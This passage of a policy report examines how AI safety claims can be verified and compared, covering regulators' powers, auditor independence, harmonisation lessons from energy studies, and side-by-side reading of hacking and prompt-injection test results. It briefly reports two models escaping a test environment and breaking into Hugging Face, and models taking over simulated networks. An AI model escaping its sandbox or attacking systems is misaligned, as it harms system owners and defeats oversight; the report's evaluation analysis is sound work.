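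These scores measure only what was reported. A fully independent evaluator could score zero because it never mentioned who paid, and a report that disclosed and justified having no outside review would get full marks for review. The reports are also old by AI standards. Still, it takes about two sentences to disclose how an outside evaluator was selected and paid, and readers can't judge the evaluator's independence without that information.

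### Blind tests

An auditor may confirm that a developer ran a test correctly without knowing whether the model had already seen the questions. NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026 to address this. PYMNTS reports that researchers contribute datasets, which NIST withholds from developers, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST scores every model on the same criteria and tells each developer how its model compares with the others.

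The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it won't help the bank soon. NIST also warns that results on so few datasets don't predict performance in general and don't amount to government approval. But the arrangement would suit prompt injection tests well, because a public body would hold the attacks and no developer could train on them in advance or choose its own grader.

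A developer could still submit a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells, so NIST would have to repeat part of the test through a customer account. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can also stay out, though a buyer could reasonably ask why its model is missing from the results.

### What officials can demand

California's SB 53 gives officials more power to punish than to inspect. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

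*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. It also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

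ARI seems closer to the truth about verification under the current law. An official who doubts a figure can investigate and perhaps sue, but SB 53 has no routine for rerunning the test. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet opponents' objections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The Carnegie report makes a good case that the law will produce evidence for better laws later. That evidence is useful to legislators, but not to a buyer who needs to know now whether a figure is true.

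Incident reports could reveal problems that tests missed, but SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover the hack, and State Senator Scott Wiener called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California's annual reports on the incidents the law does cover start in 2027 and will be anonymised and aggregated, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so the bank won't learn from them which company's model went wrong.

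The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists them by article of the AI Act. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also have a model taken off the market. Of the authorities compared here, it is the only one with an explicit power to test the product itself, as appliance inspectors do.

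| | What officials can get | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Risk summaries like California's, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same as New York, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
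| European Union | Documents, access to the model, and changes to it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The size of the penalty matters because detection is uncertain. Suppose a false safety figure brings a developer $10 million in profit and the chance of getting caught is one in ten. A $1 million fine then costs $100,000 on average, so a developer that cared only about money would publish the false figure. Under the EU's limit, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, or €60 million on average with the same chance of getting caught. Real fines may be far lower.

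The AI Office may struggle to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Thirty-six people could probably check a few important claims about each frontier model, but not whole model reports.

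Officials therefore depend on tips. The EU has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and firms that build on a model, such as the software firm that sells the bank its agent, can complain if the model's developer gives them inadequate documentation. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's law doesn't, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

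### Misleading statements

A regulator can also act against a false safety claim without any AI law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The subpoenas don't show that either company misled anyone. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't have to wait for an agreed standard test.

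However, the law punishes specific false statements more easily than vague ones. "Leaks in under 4% of cases" can turn out to be false, while "built with safety in mind" hardly can, so a cautious lawyer may advise a developer to publish less. The EU has tried to solve this problem for environmental advertising with Directive (EU) 2024/825. Since September 27, 2026, companies can't call a product "eco-friendly" or "green" unless they can show recognised excellent environmental performance. They also can't make a claim about a whole product that is true of only one part, or display a sustainability label that is not backed by a certification scheme or public authority.

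Similar rules would work for AI. A developer that advertised its agent as "safe" would have to name the risk and the test, and it couldn't use a good prompt-injection result to suggest that the whole model was safe. The rules would stop developers from gaining an advantage by being vague, though they wouldn't prove that the reported result was correct.

### Public summaries and confidential annexes

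Some of the evidence for a safety claim has to stay secret because it could help an attacker or a competitor. Private test questions have to stay secret from the developer, so someone else has to keep the file containing them.

A developer can meet most of these concerns by publishing a summary and putting the rest in a confidential annex. The summary should contain what a reader needs for comparison, such as the unit, the version, the safeguards, the number of cases and the results, which rarely help an attacker. The annex would hold the successful attacks, the prompts and the full elicitation method. An outside body would then read both parts and sign a statement that the summary matches the annex and that nothing in the annex would change the conclusion. The statement should also list what the body asked to see but didn't get.

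Illinois will require a similar audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking, which protects secrets but makes it harder to recheck a calculation later. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

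Lawyers disagree about what this audit covers. Latham & Watkins reads it as checking compliance with the whole law, while DLA Piper reads it as checking only the section on safety frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor might not have to look at the test results in a model report, which are the part the bank reads.

The developer also decides what to redact, though it has to justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency receive only the redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to the full report. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the state could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. Unless it does, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows what the developer redacted. The law should give the Attorney General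 the full report, because a regulator can't tell from the redacted copy whether the redactions were necessary.

### Who chooses the auditor

A signed statement is less reliable if the developer chose and paid the auditor that signed it. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The developer can also approach several auditors until one approves its report. If five auditors each had an independent 20% chance of approving a weak report, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

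The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other staff rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

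Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor, and setting waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want research into other ways of paying auditors. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI or other products, so some of their employers could gain from a growing market for audits. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, and a competent paper on auditing would be hard to write without such people.

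Experts are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A long waiting period between such jobs would make auditors more independent but could leave too few of them.

California has started to regulate the auditors themselves. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law on independent verification organisations and another on a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up the registry by January 1, 2029, and that from then on unregistered people can't carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance,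 a trade association, objected that they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. Virginia may not have one yet, since DLA Piper describes the state's law as directing officials to study whether a framework is feasible.

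With a registry, the state could easily copy the Gujarat method. Developers could pay into a fund, and the state could randomly assign each one an auditor with the right expertise. The state could also test auditors as the Government Accountability Office tested Energy Star, by planting known errors in some of the files they review. An auditor that missed 15 out of 20 errors should lose its registration.

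### A checking plan for one claim

Suppose the developer of the bank's agent claims, "As sold on October 1, with its filter on, the agent leaks messages in no more than 4% of attack cases." The developer found 60 leaks in 2,000 cases, or 3%, and declared the upper end of the interval. The bank could check the claim as follows.

| Step | Terms |
|---|---|
| Documents | The boundary statement, results for each case, the grader's instructions, any runs left out, and the contract with any outside tester |
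| Identity | The developer signs a statement that customers receive the tested version, and the tester uses an ordinary customer account, with written permission to attack it |
| Tester | A laboratory that a public body or a group of buyers assigns |
| Sample | 400 new attack cases of the same kind, which the developer hasn't seen |
| Tolerance | 16 leaks or fewer is a pass. With 17 or more, the laboratory runs another 1,200 cases, and the claim fails if those produce 60 leaks or more |
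| Cost | The buyers pay, unless the claim fails |

The second run protects honest developers from bad luck. If the agent's true rate is 3%, it will need the second run about one time in ten. The claim will fail about 2% of the time if the true rate is 4%, and about 90% of the time if it is 6%. These figures assume that the cases are unrelated, so the laboratory shouldn't pad the sample with rewordings of the same attack. As with refrigerators, only the tester may use the tolerance.

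If the claim fails, the developer should correct the published figure within five working days, tell its customers and pay for the test, whatever the cause. The bank should be able to cancel without a penalty. For the next year, the developer's figures for this risk should come from an assigned laboratory. If the documents suggest that the developer knew the figure was wrong, the bank should send them to a consumer protection authority. These terms have to be in the contract before the bank buys the agent, because a leak of customer emails is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

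## Putting two existing reports on a common basis

The bank can write a checking plan into its contract with a supplier, but it first has to choose that supplier by comparing reports that follow no common rule. Life-cycle analysts make published results comparable by recalculating them on common assumptions, which they call harmonisation. How well this works depends mostly on how much detail the original reports contain.

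### Six studies of ethanol

In the early 2000s, researchers disagreed about whether making ethanol from corn takes more energy than the fuel provides. In *Ethanol Can Contribute to Energy and Environmental Goals* (2006), Farrell, Plevin and colleagues recalculated six of the conflicting studies. They broke each study's calculation into its components, replaced outdated figures and gave all six the same system boundary.

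Much of the disagreement was about by-products. A plant that turns corn into ethanol also produces animal feed, which saves another producer the energy of making feed. To use invented numbers, suppose a litre of ethanol contains 21 megajoules and takes 24 to make, a loss of 3. If the feed saves 4 megajoules elsewhere, subtracting them from the 24 leaves 20 for the ethanol, and the loss becomes a gain of 1. Farrell and colleagues found that the studies reporting a loss had wrongly ignored by-products and had used some obsolete data.

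After the corrections, all six studies supported the conclusion that ethanol takes much less petroleum to make than gasoline does. The team itself estimated a net energy gain of about 20%, according to Grist's *Ethanol decent on efficiency but not on greenhouse gases, study finds*. Greenhouse gases fell by only about 13%, FacilitiesNet reported, and that figure was much less certain. The team could make these corrections because the studies listed their inputs in enough detail to rebuild the calculations. It also put its model online so that anyone could change an assumption and rerun the calculation.

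David Pimentel, whose work was among the six studies, told Grist that the team had left out farm machinery and overvalued the by-products. Patzek argued in *The Real Biofuel Cycles* (2006) that the team had not defined its system boundaries.

Cleveland, Hall and Herendeen (2006) made a different objection in *Energy Returns on Ethanol Production*, that breaking even is the wrong test. They read the Berkeley results as implying that corn ethanol returns about 1.2 to 1.6 units of energy for each unit invested. The surplus at the high end, 0.6 units, is three times the surplus at the low end, 0.2 units. On their figures, the United States invests about 10 units of energy in fossil fuels to get 90 units net, and would have to invest between 145 and 500 to get the same from corn. Harmonisation can't settle this kind of objection, which is about what question to ask rather than about the data.

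Sometimes a single input explains nearly all of the difference between two estimates. Another letter published with Cleveland and colleagues' dealt with ethanol from woody plant material. Pimentel and Patzek had estimated its return at 0.69, and Farrell's team at 8.3. Pimentel and Patzek assumed that the factory buys more than 25 megajoules of energy per litre. All the other studies assumed it buys none, because it can burn the part of the plant that doesn't become fuel. A reader who finds an assumption like this can ask which kind of factory people will build instead of arguing about the totals.

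### Two thousand studies of electricity

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, used a quicker method on far more studies. NREL's *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Electricity Generation* describes how its analysts screened more than 2,100 publications on power plants for quality, relevance and transparency, and kept fewer than 15%. They then adjusted the results in two stages. First they applied the same boundary and the same factors for converting other gases to carbon dioxide equivalents to every study, and then they assumed the same performance for every plant of a given type.

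Wind power shows why the second stage matters. The published studies assumed that turbines average from 9% to 71% of their maximum output. Most of a turbine's emissions come from making it, so for the same turbine, a study that assumes 15% will report about twice the emissions per kilowatt-hour as one that assumes 30%. NREL used 30% for turbines on land and 40% for those at sea.

The spread of estimates fell by about 25% to 70%, depending on the technology, while the median typically moved by 20% or less. Warner and Heath (2012), in *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Nuclear Electricity Generation*, give the details for the most common type of reactor. Of the 274 references they found, 27 passed the screening and supplied usable figures, giving 99 estimates.

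| Grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour | Published | Harmonised |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 13 | 12 |
| Width of the middle half of the estimates | 23 | 17 |
| Gap between lowest and highest | 220 | 110 |

Nearly all the narrowing came from adjusting the performance assumptions, especially how long a plant operates. Adding missing stages, such as decommissioning, hardly changed the spread. Warner and Heath did not guess at anything a study hadn't reported, so they could adjust 91 of the 99 estimates for the plant's lifetime but only 61 for its output and 60 for its efficiency. They also wrote to researchers for missing details, with limited success.

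After harmonisation, the largest remaining difference was between methods. Studies that traced individual processes had a median of 7.2 grams, while those that also used industry statistics had a median of 22. This is probably the truncation problem again, which using a common plant lifetime does not fix. Warner and Heath warn that "improved precision does not imply improved accuracy", so estimates that agree after harmonisation may all be too low.

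Choosing which studies to keep can matter more than recalculating them. An earlier review of nuclear power reported an average of 66 grams, about five times the median Warner and Heath reported. They attribute almost all of the difference to their decisions to exclude a crude method that tends to give very high estimates and to report the median instead of the average. Both decisions are defensible, but anyone who harmonises AI safety reports should decide which results to exclude before seeing which model benefits.

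Some comparisons don't need this work. Even the highest published estimate for nuclear power, about 220 grams, was far below the median for coal, 1,001 grams. Comparing nuclear power with wind is harder because both have low emissions and, according to *Background and Reflections on the Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization Project*, each of the project's six articles took a slightly different approach.

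### Reports that readers can recalculate

NREL's analysts had to work backwards from finished publications. In *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?*, Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026) want analysts to publish life-cycle calculations in a form that others can inspect and reuse. They write about electronics, where hardly anyone can measure a product's emissions directly. An analyst may instead estimate the impact of a smartphone's circuit board from its area and number of layers, then combine that estimate with dozens of others. An error or outdated figure in one estimate can pass unnoticed into the total.

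Corlay and colleagues set four requirements. Each model should have a recorded lineage and a clearly defined scope, readers should be able to trace a result from end to end, and someone should keep the models from becoming obsolete. To meet these, they propose an open repository that keeps every version, maps the dependencies between models, and automatically checks that the models fit together. Someone who doubted a 40-year lifetime could then replace it and see the effect on the result. Corlay and colleagues acknowledge that trade secrets limit access to factory data, and their proposal doesn't solve that problem.

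AI developers could do something similar more easily, because the software that runs a test can record every attempt. The equivalent of an open model would be the record of each attempt, the grader's decisions and the code that turns them into a score. Full records of successful hacking would help attackers, but they would learn very little from a grid showing only whether the model passed or failed each task in each run. A grid for 40 tasks and five runs has 200 entries and fits on one page.

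### Two reports on one hacking test

Suppose two developers publish results on the same test of 40 hacking tasks, without such a grid.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 60% | 45% |
| Tasks solved | 21 of 35 | 18 of 40 |
| Tasks dropped | 5 | None |
| Runs | Best of five | One |
| Safeguards | Off | On, with four refusals |

A reader wants to know which of the two models is better at hacking when unrestricted. Model A's reported score is 15 points higher than the other model's.

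The dropped tasks are the easiest to deal with. A's score on all 40 tasks would be between 52.5% (21 out of 40), if it failed all five dropped tasks, and 65% (26 out of 40), if it solved them all. If A's developer dropped the tasks because they were faulty, it makes more sense to drop them for B as well, which requires B's result on each task.

B's four refusals can be treated the same way. Counting them as failures gives 45%, and counting them as successes gives 22 out of 40, or 55%. The higher figure is an upper limit only if the safeguards didn't lower B's score in any other way. For example, a filter might have cut off an answer halfway through a task, and the report might have recorded that as an ordinary failure.

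The ranges are now 52.5% to 65% for A and 45% to 55% for B. They overlap, so A could be as much as 20 points ahead or 2.5 points behind, even before allowing for chance.

The best-of-five score is much harder to deal with. It could mean that the developer published the best of five complete runs, or that it counted a task as solved if any of the five runs solved it. Under the first meaning, if A had a 50% chance on every task each time, it would average 50%, and its best run would typically score about 60%. If it solved the same 21 tasks in every run, it would average 60% and gain nothing from reporting the best run. The published score fits both cases. Under either meaning, a reader can work out only that A solved between 4.2 and 21 of the 35 tasks in an average run, which is too wide a range to be useful. Converting the score to a different number of attempts would require the number of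 successes on each task.

| Difference | What the reader can do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages out of 35 and out of 40 | Go back to the number of tasks solved | Repaired |
| A's five dropped tasks | Count them all as failures, then all as successes | Bounded, 52.5% to 65% |
| B's four refusals | The same | Bounded, 45% to 55% |
| A's best of five runs | Ask for the run logs | Not recovered |
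| A's score with safeguards on | Ask whether the developer ran that test | Not recovered |

The last row concerns what customers could do with the two products as sold, which is a different question. It gives a figure of 45% for B and none for A.

B's developer could also run its model five times with safeguards off and score it as A's developer did. That would probably be quicker than waiting for A's logs, but it requires a new test, and it may be better to have one tester run that test on both models.

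### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of OpenAI's own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so the tests could run. OpenAI says it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, and it explains with unusual openness why they would have been difficult.

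OpenAI's models can receive a "developer message" as well as a system prompt. The Claude models had no similar mechanism, so OpenAI left developer messages out of the tests. This made conditions more equal but less like real use. In one test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and resist students' attempts to get the answer. With a developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. A reader comparing products would want those figures, even though there are no matching ones for Claude.

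The grader caused a different problem. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguised in about 20 ways, and had another AI system grade the answers. Claude seemed somewhat easier to trick than o3 and o4-mini. Staff read the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors. Claude often redirected a request instead of refusing it, and the grader tended to mark that as a failure. Even allowing for the grader's mistakes, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the others. Using the same grader for both companies' models was therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

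Refusals also complicated the tests of factual accuracy, in which the models couldn't search the web. The Claude models made few false statements but refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On one set of short questions, OpenAI's o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than the Claude models, in about the same ratio. Recalculating the scores can't settle which did better, because that depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

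OpenAI had also developed some of the tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models. For one test, people had found conversations that made particular models break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did slightly better than o3, which isn't surprising, because nobody had searched for conversations that made Claude fail.

A bias like this can still be useful if its direction is known. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Since OpenAI had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models, this result is mild evidence in OpenAI's favour. The evidence would be stronger if the scenarios had targeted the larger models OpenAI was comparing.

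Findings are most reliable where both companies' tests agree. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. OpenAI's tests of disguised requests gave a similar result, with different questions and a different grader. But o4-mini resisted disguised requests well in OpenAI's tests and was among the models more willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's. A reader can conclude that o3 was harder to misuse than GPT-4o, but should be more careful about o4-mini.

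The comparison also came too late for many buyers. It was out of date when it appeared because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August.

### Tests by government institutes

A government institute that sells no models can run the same test on models from several companies. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes two simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses for this. Taking over the first, a corporate network, requires 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. No model had taken control of the second, an industrial control system, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

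On the corporate network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3, but an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview also succeeded in only 3. Two versions of one model therefore differed as much as the two companies' models did. Chance could also explain the difference between the companies' models, since two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The institute's results do establish that both companies' models could sometimes take over a network of this kind without help, which may matter more to a regulator than which model was ahead.

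The institute was building harder tests with active defences, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a network whose owners are defending it. The comparison can also depend on cost. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview exceptionally precise for each token used, but that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

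Institutes in different countries would also have to test in similar ways before anyone could combine their results. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a first list of agreed practices in February, together with the questions on which members hadn't agreed. After its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI wrote that more standardisation would make such exercises easier and that the British and American institutes were well placed to help.

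### A procedure for readers

Someone with two reports and a few hours can work through these steps:

1. Write down the claim, including whether it concerns the model alone or the product as sold.
2. Confirm that both reports used the same version of the test. About half of the repeated results in *Evaluation Cards* differed noticeably, so the name alone isn't enough.
3. List every difference in tasks, runs, attempts, safeguards, tools, token limits, grading and model version. Treat anything a report leaves out as a difference.
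4. Repair what the published counts allow.
5. For each remaining difference, calculate the result on the least and most favourable assumptions. If that isn't possible, work out which model the difference helps.
6. Ask the developers for whatever would close the largest gap, and set a deadline for the answer.
7. Add the margin for chance and choose a verdict.

| Verdict | When to use it | What the reader may say |
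|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Every difference that could change the answer has a repair | The size of the gap, with its margin for chance |
| Comparable within bounds | Every remaining difference has a useful limit, or a known direction | The smallest and largest possible gap, or which model is ahead if the bias runs against it |
| Not comparable | At least one difference that could change the answer has neither | Each result on its own, without a ranking |

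Models A and B are not comparable because A's score is a best-of-five score. If A's developer released its run logs, the two models would probably become comparable within bounds, though the reader might still be unable to tell which was ahead.

Whether the bank can compare its two prompt-injection results depends on the figures. Only Astra had its safeguards on in Gray Swan's tests, which favours Astra. Suppose attackers succeeded against Claude within 15 attempts in 3% of cases, compared with 8.5% for Astra. If the two sets of attacks were equally hard, the results would be comparable within bounds, and the bank could conclude that Claude did better on this test, because switching on Claude's safeguards would be unlikely to make it easier to attack. If Claude's figure were 12%, the safeguards might or might not close the gap, and the bank would have to ask Anthropic for a result with them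 switched on.
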